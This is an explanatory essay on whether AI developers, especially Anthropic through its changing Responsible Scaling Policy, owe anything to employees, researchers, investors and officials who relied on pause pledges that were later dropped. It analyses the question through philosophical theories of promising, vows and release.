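# What AI Developers Owe to People Who Relied on a Safety Pledge They Have Since Dropped

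## Background: safety pledges and what it means to drop one

An AI safety pledge is a public statement by an AI developer about what it will or won't do for the sake of safety. A developer may pledge to test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it, to stop training if the tests go badly, or to stay out of weapons work. The term includes legally binding statements as well as the many that have no legal force. Developers also drop pledges after some people have already made choices based on them, and it is an open question what, if anything, the developers still owe those people.

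Companies make public safety pledges for several reasons, and Anthropic (2026), the company behind the Claude models, has explained its own. It wanted a rule that would make its staff treat safeguards as requirements for training and launching a model. It hoped that rivals would copy the rule, and that the copies would become industry standards or feed into law. It also thought that the moment a model crossed a publicly announced danger threshold would be a good time to persuade governments and other companies to act. An internal rule could have met the first aim, but the others required outsiders to hear the pledge and take it seriously, and people who take a pledge seriously may act on it.

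### The pause commitment from 2023 to 2025

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) on September 19, 2023. The policy concerns catastrophic risk, which Anthropic (2023) defined as large-scale devastation, such as thousands of deaths, directly caused by an AI model. It sorts models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. Claude was at ASL-2 in 2023. A model would reach ASL-3 if access to it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and run without human help. Each level required security measures before training and further measures before release.

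Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build models exceeded its ability to meet the safety procedures for their level. Staff would test a model each time its effective compute (roughly, computing power adjusted for better training methods) grew fourfold, and also every three months. If a test triggered a warning and the security measures for the next level did not yet exist, training would stop while staff checked whether it was a false alarm. If the warning was genuine, training would not resume until the measures were ready. Anthropic also said it would manage its finances so that it could afford to stop. The one exception was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic might then loosen its restrictions after consulting governments.

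In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a response to the British government's support for such policies, Anthropic described the pause commitment as perhaps the most notable part of its RSP. Anthropic was more guarded in the launch announcement, where it wrote that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety work falls behind, and called its commitments a current best guess that would almost certainly need correcting. Readers still disagree about how binding these commitments were.

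The headline wording became broader in October 2024. In version 2.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), Anthropic called the policy a "public commitment not to train or deploy" any model that could do catastrophic harm unless safeguards were in place to keep the risk below acceptable levels. Version 2.2 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which took effect on May 14, 2025, opens with the same sentence.

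Anthropic loosened many of the commitments beneath that sentence. Version 2.0 lengthened the testing interval from three months to six. It also widened the emergency exception to cover cases where competitors press ahead without equivalent safeguards, as Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis on the blog of the research organisation GovAI. Version 2.1, of March 2025, dropped a 2023 commitment to define the tests for each level before training models of the level below, on the ground that dangerous abilities do not emerge in neat levels. Version 2.2 removed sophisticated insiders from the list of thieves whom ASL-3 security must keep out. It kept the duty to stop training, but Anthropic could first try interim measures that gave the same level of assurance, and it expected to need anything stronger only rarely.

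Anthropic had withdrawn something it called a commitment before February 2026, but it had not withdrawn its commitment to pause until then.

### Version 3.0 and after

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on February 24, 2026. It drops the sentence about not training or deploying dangerous models and the rule that training stops when safeguards lag behind. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do whatever its competitors do from what it recommends to the whole industry, and states that it cannot commit to following the recommendations on its own. Its main reason is that a developer who pauses alone may hand the lead to less careful ones. At higher levels of capability, the old policy required security strong enough to stop state-backed thieves from stealing a model, but this now appears only among the recommendations. Williams and Freund note that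 Anthropic has also dropped its promise to produce an "affirmative case", a document showing how it had reduced the risks from models with goals of their own, once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher.

Anthropic kept its ASL-3 protections and lowered none of its existing safeguards. It kept the Responsible Scaling Officer who oversees the policy, the anonymous channel for staff to report violations, and the yearly outside review of whether it follows its own procedures. It also kept its promise not to use non-disparagement agreements to silence safety concerns.

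The additions are mostly about disclosure. Every three to six months, Anthropic is to publish a Risk Report that assesses the overall danger from its models and explains why the company is going ahead. Outside review is required only when a report covers very capable models and Anthropic has redacted a significant part of the text. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists public goals, which Anthropic describes as "not hard commitments" and against which it grades itself. Anthropic has dropped its unilateral commitment to delay. It now promises to hold back a highly capable model that it cannot show to be safe only in two cases, when it has a clear lead over its rivals or when all the rivals at that level have strong safeguards that it does not yet match.

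Anthropic revised the text four more times by July. Version 3.1, dated April 2, added that the company may pause in cases the policy does not cover. In version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), that passage states that the company "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer. Anthropic described the addition in its public change log as a clarification rather than a substantive change, which seems right, because considering a pause is not a commitment to pause. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy, request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 redefined the danger threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.

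Version 3.4, dated July 8, redefined the threshold for automated AI research and narrowed access to the full Risk Reports. In February, Anthropic had promised to show these reports to all staff with regular clearance. It now promises to show them to at least 200 employees and to give the rest a lightly redacted version. None of the four revisions restored the pledge to pause unilaterally.

### Other companies

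Other developers have moved in the same direction. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), reviewers reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached a danger threshold. The institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, had asked seven outside experts to grade nine companies. The experts used public documents and press reports up to June 3, plus a survey that five of the companies answered.

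Anyone can check the finding about Anthropic against its policy. The evidence for the other three companies is thinner, because the Index's discussion of safety frameworks attributes the point to a single reviewer, who cited, for example, the room that OpenAI's framework leaves for adjusting requirements to what competitors do. The institute has long pressed for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, and several of the panel's members share its worries. In the Index, it urges Anthropic to reverse the change. This is a reason to treat the reviewers' harsher verdicts, such as that the retreat has "undermined safety frameworks across the board", as opinion, but much less of a reason to doubt that the texts changed.

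Google dropped a different kind of pledge. In June 2018, after staff protested against a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage, the company published a set of AI principles that listed weapons among the applications it would not pursue. In February 2025 it published a new version without that exclusion. Unlike the pause pledge, which concerned a situation that might never arise, the weapons exclusion applied from the day Google announced it, with no danger line or test attached. For more than six years, employees and others could therefore check whether the company was keeping it.

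### Who may have relied on a pledge

To rely on a pledge is to act, or to give up an alternative, because one expects the developer to do as it said. Quite different people may have done so:

- Employees may have taken a job, or turned down a better-paid one, because they believed that the company would stop if it had to.
- Safety researchers may have spent years on tests whose purpose was to trigger a pause.
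- Evaluators, the organisations that test models from outside, may have lent their expertise and their good name. ARC Evals, now called METR, advised Anthropic on the first RSP.
- Investors may have bought into a company that said it was planning its finances around a possible halt.
- Customers may have built products on Claude in the belief that it came from an unusually careful supplier.
- Officials may have put off legislation, or modelled it on what companies were already promising. Williams and Freund count the RSP and its imitations among the foundations of AI laws in California, New York and the European Union.
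- Rival firms may have accepted limits of their own. Eleven other companies have adopted frameworks similar to Anthropic's.
- Members of the public may have worried less, or campaigned less, than they otherwise would have.

An employee may be able to point to a conversation at a job interview, and an investor to a document. Most of the public read no more than a headline. Those differences will matter more on some accounts of the duty than on others.

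### Breaking, renouncing, revising and being released

People arguing about dropped pledges often confuse four things that are easy to tell apart in ordinary life. Suppose Ana promises on Monday to drive Ben to the airport on Friday. She breaks the promise if she stays in bed on Friday. She renounces it if she calls him on Wednesday to say she no longer considers herself bound by it. She revises the arrangement under its own rules if she said at the outset that she might send her brother instead, and then sends him. Ben releases her from the promise if he tells her not to bother because the trains are running.

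The history of the RSP includes examples of the first three. In October 2024 Anthropic itself disclosed a tiny breach, reporting that it had finished a round of evaluations three days later than its policy allowed.

The removal of the pause was a renunciation. Anthropic wrote that it was restructuring the policy before reaching the higher levels, where it expected the old requirements to become very hard to meet on its own. By that account, the pledge had not yet come due. The pledge to make an affirmative case was closer to coming due. Two weeks before version 3.0 appeared, Anthropic had determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold for requiring one, but admitted that a crossing was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. It published a report on the model's sabotage risks anyway.

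The same change was also a revision. Since 2023 the RSP has contained an amendment procedure, under which the board approves changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust and the company publishes the new text. Critics who complain that Anthropic broke its word and defenders who reply that the policy was always open to amendment are therefore addressing different questions. The procedure settles who may change the text, but not obviously what the company owes to people who acted on the old one. Similarly, a shop can change its returns policy whenever the manager approves, but a customer who bought a coat the week before may still have grounds to object.

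Unlike the other ways of dropping a pledge, release can be granted only by the promisee, the person to whom the promise was made. Anthropic's procedure gives the board a vote and the Trust a hearing, but it gives employees, customers and officials neither, so nothing in it amounts to a release by them.

### Directed and pro tanto duties

Ana's duty to Ben is what philosophers call a directed duty, meaning one owed to a particular person, who is wronged if it is not met. If a man borrows his neighbour's ladder and keeps it, he wrongs her, and she can demand it back in her own name. His duty not to drop litter in a forest is not directed, because no particular person has a claim against him if he does. Safety pledges could create either kind of duty. A developer that drops a pledge might wrong the employee who turned down another job, or it might behave badly without giving anyone a special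 claim against it.

A pro tanto duty has real weight but can be outweighed. Say a woman has promised to meet a friend for lunch and finds an injured cyclist on the way. She should stop and help, even though she will miss the lunch. Because she promised, she still owes her friend a call, an explanation and an offer of another day. A developer with a good reason for dropping a pledge may likewise be right to drop it and still owe somebody something, but only if the pledge created a duty in the first place.

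## Whether a published pledge is a promise

If Anthropic promised to pause, somebody may have a claim against it for dropping the commitment, but if it only announced a plan, perhaps nobody does. In *Conventionalism and the Wrong of Promise Breaking*, Ronquist defines promising as voluntarily taking on an obligation by communicating the intention to do so. The promiser has this obligation to the promisee, and only the promisee can release her from it.

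To tell a promise from other statements about the future, it helps to ask who may complain if the thing doesn't happen and who may call it off beforehand.

| What someone says about a lawn | Kind of statement | Who may complain | Who may cancel |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The grass will be short by Sunday." | Prediction | Nobody, unless the forecast was careless or dishonest | Nobody needs to; the speaker corrects it |
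| "I'm planning to mow your lawn on Saturday." | Statement of intention | Anyone who heard it and got no warning of a change | The speaker |
| "Our firm mows every second Saturday." | Policy | Whoever has standing under the firm's rules | Whoever has authority under the firm's rules |
| "I swear never to let a lawn run wild again." | Vow | Nobody in particular | On some accounts nobody, not even the speaker |
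| "I promise to mow your lawn on Saturday." | Promise | The neighbour, even after a warning | The neighbour |

A promise is easiest to confuse with an announced intention, since both raise expectations. In *The Mental States First Theory of Promising* (2020), Alida Liberman imagines a man who tells his elderly neighbour that he has resolved to mow the neighbour's lawn, while the neighbour's landscaper listens. If the man only announced a plan, he can change his mind as long as he warns them both. If he made the plan depend on the neighbour's agreement, and the neighbour agreed, a warning is still enough for the landscaper, but the neighbour may resent the change however early the warning comes.

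The difference matters here because Anthropic gave a warning by publishing version 3.0 before the pause commitment had come due. If it had only stated an intention, that warning was enough to meet its obligation.

Vows are harder to classify. Thomas Aquinas understood a vow as a promise to God, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008), and philosophers who leave God out have to explain how anyone can bind himself without a promisee. Thomas Hobbes thought this impossible, because a man bound only to himself can release himself whenever he likes. Kyle Fruh argues that oaths, which he distinguishes from vows, create their own kind of obligation, one that isn't owed to anybody. Liberman has argued elsewhere that both vows and oaths are resolutions with no promisee, and that some vows cannot be revoked.

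### Phrases from the old and new policy

Anthropic has used nearly all these kinds of statement, sometimes within one document. In 2023 it undertook to forecast, before each training run, what its models would be able to do, and added that the forecasts "are not hard commitments". They were predictions, so nobody could complain merely because one was wrong. The disclaimer also gives readers some reason to think that the items in the policy without one are hard commitments.

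In version 2.2, Anthropic called the RSP both "a first-of-its-kind public commitment" and "an internal operating procedure". A document can be both, but an outsider has little ground for complaint if the company changes only a procedure, such as how it organises its internal reports. Dropping the rule that training stops when safeguards are missing gives an outsider stronger grounds, because Anthropic had presented that rule to the public as a commitment.

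The 2023 phrase "we commit to pause the scaling" is worded as a promise, since it puts Anthropic under an obligation rather than describing its plans. Elsewhere in that version, the company said it expected the security and testing requirements for ASL-3 models to be "difficult, binding constraints". This may not be a stronger commitment, though it sounds like one, because engineers and economists call a constraint binding when it limits what one can do, whether or not anyone has promised to respect it.

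In Version 3.0, Anthropic explicitly declines to promise that it will follow its recommendations for the whole industry, writing that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Yet an appendix headed as a list of commitments includes the sentence "We will delay AI development and deployment as needed", which applies if Anthropic has a clear lead. That sentence has the form of a conditional promise, though a weak one, because Anthropic judges for itself whether it is in the lead and the undertaking lapses once it no longer believes that it is.

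Anthropic also describes the RSP as a "voluntary framework". All promises are voluntary when people make them, so this description doesn't settle whether keeping to the RSP is voluntary too.

### The missing promisee

It is less clear who may complain if the pause commitment is not kept, because Anthropic put the RSP on its website and addressed it to no one. Most theories of promising require uptake, meaning that the promisee must hear of the promise and accept it, or at least not refuse it. Stephen Darwall, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argues that someone whose promise is refused has only tried to promise, just as someone whose gift is refused has only tried to give it.

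The British government is the closest thing the pledge has to an addressee. In its response to that government, Anthropic described "our commitment to pause the scaling". But telling someone about a commitment is not the same as making it to them. A man who tells his doctor that he has promised his wife to give up smoking has not promised the doctor anything. In the same response, Anthropic called the RSP a set of protocols "that we are unilaterally adopting", which suggests that it was not waiting for anyone to accept.

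In its 2023 policy, Anthropic made some commitments to specific groups. It undertook to keep its partners supplied with their existing models during any pause, and to give customers "transparency and support" if an emergency disrupted their service. It named no beneficiaries for the pause itself, which is some evidence that it did not think it owed the pause to particular people.

Hallie Liberto has argued that theories of promising require too much on this point. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she uses cases in which the promisee is absent, hears of the promise late, or has not yet been specified when the obligation begins. Suppose a retiring doctor who has no buyer yet promises to hand over her patient records, in good order, to whoever buys her practice. She would still seem to do wrong if she burned the records the next morning, and a buyer who turned up a month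 later could say that she owed them to him. She would also seem to do wrong if she mailed the promise to a known buyer and burned the records before the letter arrived. Liberto explains such cases by saying that uptake has a "backward reach", meaning that acceptance can come after the obligation has already taken hold.

If Liberto is right, Anthropic may have made a promise on September 19, 2023, even though nobody in particular was listening. An engineer who read the RSP in 2024 and then joined the company could have accepted that promise late. Anthropic could not reply that it was free to withdraw at any time before she signed, since on Liberto's view the obligation can exist before the promise is accepted.

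Liberto's argument removes an obstacle to calling Anthropic's pause commitment a promise, but it does not show that the commitment was one. The doctor's promise leaves open who will receive it, but only one person will, and everybody knows how that person will qualify. The text of Anthropic's commitment does not identify recipients in this way. A reader has to supply a description, such as "whoever comes to work here because of this policy". The argument helps employees and outside partners most, and people who only saw a headline much less, because employees and partners had a definite relationship with the company and could have told it that they were accepting.

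Disbelieving a promise is different from refusing it, because a person can accept a promise while doubting that it will be kept. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, said after the change that he had never had the faintest confidence in the RSP. Some theories ground a promise in the expectations it raises, and on those theories Anthropic could hardly have promised him anything. Liberman thinks this is where such theories go wrong, because a notoriously unreliable friend who promises to repay a loan still has to repay it, even though the lender never expected to see the money.

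The pause commitment may instead have been a vow, which would explain its solemn tone and lack of an addressee. If Liberman is right that vows have no promisee, the engineer would then have no complaint of her own, even if Anthropic did wrong by dropping the commitment.

### The argument from the revision clause

A different defence of Anthropic doesn't depend on finding a promisee: the policy always said that Anthropic could revise it, so Anthropic promised nothing. The argument can be set out like this:

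1. From the first version onwards, the RSP contained a procedure by which Anthropic could change it.
2. Anyone who relied on the RSP knew this or could easily have found out.
3. A speaker who keeps the power to change an undertaking gives nobody else control over whether it stands.
4. A promise does give somebody else that control, because only the promisee can release the promiser.
5. So Anthropic promised nothing when it published the RSP.

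Premises 1 and 2 are true. On the first page of the 2023 policy, Anthropic wrote that its framework "will evolve over time". Premise 4 follows from the ordinary definition of a promise. The argument therefore depends on premise 3, which has some merit. In Liberman's example, someone says he promises to come to a friend's concert but hasn't made a promise, because he adds that he isn't committed to sticking to the plan, especially if he gets a better offer.

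But he has kept the power to change everything for any reason. Premise 3 is much less plausible when the power is narrower, so the argument depends on what the revision clause allowed Anthropic to change.

Perhaps the clause allowed Anthropic only to improve the policy's details. A caterer who promises dinner for eighty and reserves the right to alter the menu may serve trout instead of salmon, but she must still provide dinner. Parts of the 2023 text support this reading. Anthropic wrote that it expected most updates to be "incremental", and gave as examples adding a new safety level and slightly modifying the tests. It reserved "a substantial loosening of these restrictions" for a separate emergency exception, which seems unnecessary if the ordinary procedure already allowed the company to remove the core of the policy. On this reading, premise 3 is false, and the clause did not permit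 Anthropic to remove the pause.

"We expect" introduces a prediction, which weakens this reading. Anthropic did not write that it would make only incremental changes, and "most" allows for other kinds.

The clause may instead have let Anthropic change anything, provided it followed the set procedure. A landlord who may end a tenancy on two months' notice has still promised to let the tenant stay until the notice runs out. Anthropic would likewise have promised to follow whatever text was in force, and to change it only through its amendment procedure. That is a real but limited promise, and the company appears to have kept it. It published version 3.0 on the day it took effect, with a log of the changes, so the engineer who joined in 2024 got the open notice she was entitled to.

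If the clause let Anthropic drop the core of the policy whenever it saw fit, then premise 3 holds and the conclusion follows. But "We commit to pause" would then have meant "we currently plan to pause", which conflicts with much of what Anthropic wrote. In 2023 the company said that it wanted to "establish clear expectations and accountability". In version 3.0, it says that the previous policy "committed" it to reducing the risks from its models whether or not other developers did the same. That is hard to reconcile with the view that the old policy committed the company to nothing.

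The 2023 text seems to give Anthropic something between a power to change details and a power to change anything by the set procedure. The procedure did not rule out removing the pause, but a careful reader could reasonably think that Anthropic would remove it only in an emergency. That reader would have been encouraged by a footnote where Anthropic wrote that its own models posing a catastrophic risk did not become acceptable "just because other language models pose a catastrophic risk."

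Someone who first read the policy in 2025 had weaker grounds, because Anthropic had by then widened the exception to cover less careful competitors. But Anthropic did not invoke that exception in February 2026. It wrote that the situation it feared, in which one developer pauses while others race on, "has not yet arisen".

### The dispute over what Anthropic's staff said

Many people learned about the RSP from Anthropic employees rather than by reading it. When version 3.0 came out, an argument began over what those employees had said. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) collected much of that argument in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (April 2026). He thinks Anthropic broke important promises, but he is glad it admitted the change openly.

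Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum about AI risk, makes the most direct accusation. He says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the RSP bound the company to the mast, as Odysseus had his sailors bind him so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. The subject came up because he thought Anthropic had broken an earlier assurance not to push forward the frontier of AI capabilities, and he was pressing them about it. He also recalls employees saying they were ready to pause if they could not protect their models from state-backed hackers.

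Habryka calls Anthropic's old Responsible Scaling Policy unworkable and says that dropping it was right, but that people who break promises should answer for it.

Most of those conversations were private, but some of the evidence is public. A critic complained online that the RSP did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at the company, replied that the conditions under which Anthropic "commits to pausing" were very clear, quoted the sentence in which the company committed itself, and told the critic that he evidently hadn't read the policy. After the change, Hubinger said that he had been defending only the clarity of the thresholds and had not said that Anthropic would never move them.

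This is a fair account of the question Hubinger was answering, since the critic asked where the lines were and he pointed to them. It is less convincing about what a reader would have understood from his answer. Hubinger wrote of commitments throughout and, according to Mowshowitz, also saw a substantial chance that they would one day force Anthropic to pause. He seems to have believed that the policy constrained the company to some extent.

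Holden Karnofsky, who helped devise the idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023 and led the work on version 3.0, concedes that it was easy to get the impression that Anthropic had bound itself to pause unilaterally, and that Anthropic is responsible for that impression. But he had always regarded the original as a first version and expected large revisions. In his view, its main purposes never required ironclad commitments, because a company will work hard to avoid the embarrassment of missing a standard it set for itself. He has also asked for specifics on who promised what to whom and says he has seen few. Habryka accepts that Karnofsky has been consistent about this. However, Karnofsky joined Anthropic full-time only in January 2025, so his memory is a weak guide to what other employees were saying in 2023.

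Habryka's testimony is one man's recollection of conversations with people he was arguing with, and he has been a severe critic of Anthropic. Ruben Bloom's account gives it some support. He says that Anthropic employees told him in 2022 that the company "commits to not push the frontier", and that the RSP later became the reason to worry less. These accounts and Hubinger's public comments make it likely that at least some staff described the RSP as firmer than it turned out to be. Nobody has established how many did so, or in what words.

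### Whether a spoken assurance can make the text a promise

Suppose the RSP by itself was only a policy. If an employee tells a job candidate "we will stop if we have to, and you can hold us to it", that statement supplies most of what the published text lacked to be a promise. It is made to a specific person, who hears it and accepts it if she takes the job partly because of it.

Whether Anthropic itself has promised her anything depends on who was speaking. An engineer who has no say over training runs cannot commit the company to halting one. But if the speaker helped write the policy, as Habryka says some of the people he talked to had done, or was recruiting for the company, a listener could reasonably suppose that the speaker represented Anthropic. Whether the speaker is also personally bound is a separate question.

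Many of the reported assurances, such as "The RSP binds us", described the policy rather than promising to keep it. If such a description was false, the speaker misinformed the listener, which may be a serious wrong but is not a broken promise. Liberman holds that a person has to recognise that she is making a promise in order to make one, and she thinks it plausible that the other party must recognise that he is accepting one. In her example, a client tells a personal trainer that she has resolved to lift weights five times a week if the trainer will work with her, and the trainer agrees. The client has announced a plan and won support for it, but neither of them thinks she has made a promise. Similarly, Hubinger was probably not promising anything when correcting a stranger's reading of the RSP.

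How a company's staff describe a policy can still affect what the written text amounts to. Davis, in *Contracts in United States Common Law*, gives a legal definition in which a promise must "justify a promisee in understanding that a commitment has been made". The test is what the listener could reasonably understand, whatever the speaker privately meant. Morality need not follow the law, but this test is sensible outside the courts too. If the staff who wrote an ambiguous policy keep saying that it is binding, their listeners are entitled to read it that way, and the company cannot easily fall back on a looser reading that it let those staff deny.

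A founder's assurance to one person that Anthropic would follow its Responsible Scaling Policy does not turn the policy into a promise to everyone. Two engineers might have joined the company in the same week of 2024. One had asked a founder whether Anthropic would really stop if the policory required it, and was told it would. The other had only skimmed the policy online. Both relied on the policy, but Anthropic may have made a promise only to the engineer who asked. If it owes the other anything, the duty probably has to come from something other than a promise.

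## The view that only the promisee can end the duty

Suppose the founder who told a new engineer that Anthropic really would stop was making her a promise on the company's behalf. On one family of theories, Anthropic did not end its duty to her by renouncing the pause, because only she could end it.

These theories treat promising as a normative power, an ability to create or remove duties simply by communicating that one is doing so. Many acts change a person's duties without using such a power. A man who insults his sister acquires a duty to apologise, but he didn't insult her in order to acquire it. A patient who tells her doctor to go ahead does use a normative power, because her words alone make it permissible for him to touch her. David Hume thought it as mysterious as transubstantiation that a person could create a duty by declaring it. Seana Shiffrin's *Promising, Intimate Relationships,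 and Conventionalism* (2007) argues that this is no stranger than a patient giving permission by saying so.

Ana's promise to drive Ben to the airport shows how the power works. Before she promises on Monday, she is free to drive him or stay at home. Once she has promised, Ben can hold her to the drive or let her off. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, described the promisee as having a "temporary authority or sovereignty" over the promiser's will in one specific matter. When Ana rings on Wednesday to say that she no longer considers herself bound, she is trying to make a decision that now belongs to Ben. Her call may save him a wasted morning, but it doesn't cancel her duty, just as a man who has sold his bicycle can't cancel the sale by announcing that he wants it back.

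In 1625, Hugo Grotius took the comparison with property seriously and thought that a promiser gives away part of his liberty. David Owens (2016), in *Promises and Conflicting Obligations*, doubts that anything literally passes from one person to the other. Either way, the promisee decides whether the promiser may back out.

### Why people might have this power

Hart grounded the power in freedom of choice. People have an interest in being able to change who decides what, and a promise makes such a change between two people on one matter. Applying Hart's view means looking for someone Anthropic put in charge of its choice. The engineer who asked the founder is a plausible candidate, but people who only read the website are not, because Anthropic's board kept the power to change the policy. Hart also thought a promiser may still have the duty when, all things considered, he ought not to perform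 it.

Joseph Raz defended the power to bind oneself on the grounds that it gives people more control over their lives and lets them cooperate with others who depend on them. He added that the value of such powers needs a somewhat different explanation when institutions hold them. This matters here because Anthropic is a company, so the point about control over one's life doesn't apply to it.

In *Is There a Reason to Keep Promises?* (2012), Raz gave up part of his earlier account of why promises bind. According to Andrea Faggion's *Promises as protected reasons* (2025), he came to think that a promise assures the promisee that the promiser may not decide for her that she would no longer benefit. She can then build plans on the promise that would otherwise be unwise. A researcher who spends five years designing tests to trigger a pause has relied heavily on that assurance, and Anthropic would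 have a stronger reason to keep a promise to her than to someone whose plans did not depend on it.

Raz's later view also counts against Anthropic's argument that pausing alone may only help less careful rivals. If Anthropic promised the pause to protect other people, the argument amounts to telling them that a pause would no longer do them good. On Raz's view, it is up to them to judge whether that is true, and they may agree with Anthropic.

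Owens thinks people often want authority over what others do for its own sake. In *A simple theory of promising* (2006), he rejects the common assumption that promises matter because they give us reliable information about how others will act. On his account, Ben wants the right to decide whether Ana drives him, not just to know whether she will. Version 3.0 of the RSP fares worse under this theory than under the others. Readers now learn more from the Risk Reports about what the company is doing, but any promisees among them have lost their say over whether it stops.

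Raz doubted that morality protects such an interest. He pointed out that promisees have little control over what others promise them, since they can only refuse a promise or cancel it. It is also unclear why anyone should have a duty to satisfy a mere wish to be in charge. People may have a much better reason, their safety, for wanting a veto over a dangerous technology, but Owens's theory is supposed to work without appealing to safety.

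Shiffrin argues that people need the power to promise if they are to have close relationships as equals. Erik Zhang (2015), in *Promissory Obligation and Its Structure of Justification*, describes her example of two friends who are thinking of moving to the same city. One friend wants to go only if the other does, and he intends to go but hasn't settled on it. She is in the weaker position, because she may give up her flat and job for nothing, and he could exploit her eagerness. He can correct the imbalance by promising to go.

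An engineer who leaves a university post for an AI company is in much the same position as the keener friend. She gives up her old job immediately, while the company can change its plans later. Shiffrin's theory therefore applies better to employees and close partners than to strangers who read the policy online.

But she also sets fewer conditions for being a promisee than many philosophers do. She denies that the promisee must believe the promiser will keep the promise, and doubts that he must accept it, so long as he can easily refuse it or release the promiser. If Anthropic made a promise to the public at all, even people who never believed it would keep its word could be promisees, and the company would then have needed release from many more people.

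### The argument for a duty that survives

Applied to the pause, the view gives this argument:

1. Anthropic made a valid promise to pause.
2. Only release by the promisee ends a promise.
3. No promisee has released Anthropic.
4. So Anthropic still has the duty, even if its change of policy has cost nobody anything.

Premise 1 is plausible for the engineer who got a personal assurance but doubtful for people who only read the text. Liam Murphy (2025) raises a deeper objection in *If You Do Have the Power to Promise, We'll Grant you All*. He thinks Raz and others infer that people have the power to promise from the fact that it would be good if they had it. He points out that if a university's rules let the dean suspend students, the dean has that power even if a faculty committee would use it better. Likewise, it might be excellent if AI companies could bind themselves to the whole public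 by publishing a document. If Murphy is right, this might be a reason to create rules that let them do so, but it doesn't show that they already can.

Shiffrin's answer for promises between friends is that people who couldn't bind themselves to one another couldn't have decent relationships. That answer is hard to extend to a company and its readers, who mostly have no relationship to protect.

Premise 2 is too strong as it stands, because a promise can lapse without release. Elizabeth Brake (2012), in *Minimizing Marriage*, allows that fraud can void a promise, as can a failure by the other side to do its part. Owens adds some cases in which circumstances end the duty. If a woman has promised to go on holiday with a friend and is injured just before they leave, the injury may be serious enough that the promise no longer binds her. A more attractive invitation is different, because her promise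 rules out treating it as a reason to cancel. (Whether competition between AI companies is more like the injury or the invitation depends on how far changed circumstances can justify dropping a pledge.)

The premise can be weakened to say that a promiser cannot end the duty merely by announcing that it is over. This weaker premise is enough for the argument if nothing else has ended the duty.

Premise 3 appears to be true. Anthropic's amendment procedure gave promisees no vote, and neither silence after the announcement nor agreement with the change releases Anthropic from the duty. A lender may agree that a borrower was right to spend the repayment on medicine and still not forgive the debt. Similarly, Oliver Habryka can consistently approve of dropping the old policy and still want the people who broke their promises to answer for it.

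### Who could release a promise to the public

If Anthropic did make a promise to the public, it might need a release from every member. Imagine a landowner who promises each of the forty households around a meadow that he will never build on it. If thirty-nine release him, he still has a duty to the fortieth not to build. He can at least ask all forty, but Anthropic doesn't know who read its policy and could never collect all the releases. It could, however, ask the much smaller group to whom its leaders or recruiters gave personal assurances, and each of those people could decide whether to release it.

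A body that represented everyone in the world whom an AI catastrophe might harm could perhaps release the company on their behalf, but no such body exists. A town council can plausibly release a builder who promised the town a park, because the residents have a recognised way of choosing people to act for them. The British government could release Anthropic from a promise made to it, but not from a promise made to an engineer in San Francisco. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a poor substitute for a representative body, because the public had no part in choosing its members. Approval by the company's own board doesn't count as release by the promisees either, because the board acts for the promiser.

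The remaining possibility is that nobody can release the company, which is a problem for the theories themselves. Hart and Owens explain a promise by the authority it gives the promisee. If nobody can use that authority, it is doubtful that anyone has it, and the pledge starts to look like a vow. This suggests that a pledge to the public at large is usually not a promise in their sense, though a company may make real promises to particular people when it repeats the pledge to them.

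Anyone who holds that a safety pledge is a promise only the promisee can end has to explain how later generations could escape one that turns out to be a mistake. Suppose the founders of a hospital promise the public in 1920 that it will never admit patients with tuberculosis, to protect its other patients. By 1960 doctors can cure the disease with antibiotics, and the staff want to open a ward for it. Most of the people who heard the promise are dead, and no living person can release the hospital from it on behalf of them all. It would be absurd if the staff had to keep turning tuberculosis patients away.

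A defender of the view can say that the promise was meant to last only while the disease endangered other patients, or that the good of treating people now outweighs it. Both replies are sensible, but both rely on the change in medicine to free the staff. Without that change, a new board could not have freed itself by declaring that it no longer felt bound.

A developer can avoid much of this difficulty when it drafts a pledge. It could name an outside body whose consent it must get before lifting the pledge, and let the people it hopes to reassure help choose that body's members. That would give someone outside the company real control over the decision, which Anthropic's procedure did not do.

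### Marriage vows

Divorce is a hard case for anyone who thinks that only the promisee can end the duty. Brake points out that three common beliefs conflict: that wedding vows are promises, that breaking a promise is wrong unless the promisee releases the promiser or a weightier moral consideration overrides it, and that one spouse may generally leave an unhappy marriage even if the other objects. In one of her examples, Ann and Frank lose their young son, and in her grief Ann comes to see Frank as distant and unreliable. After much counselling she leaves him against his will, and Brake thinks she has done nothing wrong.

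Brake rejects two easy explanations. In her view, unhappiness doesn't excuse Ann, because a man who promises someone a yacht still owes it even if he then finds that the cost will stop him from seeing Venice. The couple's mistaken belief that their love would last is no excuse either. Brake compares them to someone who agrees to sell a painting for $100, knowing there is a 40 percent chance that it is a Picasso. He can't back out when it turns out to be one, because he knew the odds. Her own solution is that a vow to love someone is not a promise, because people can't promise what they can't control, and they can't control whether they go on loving.

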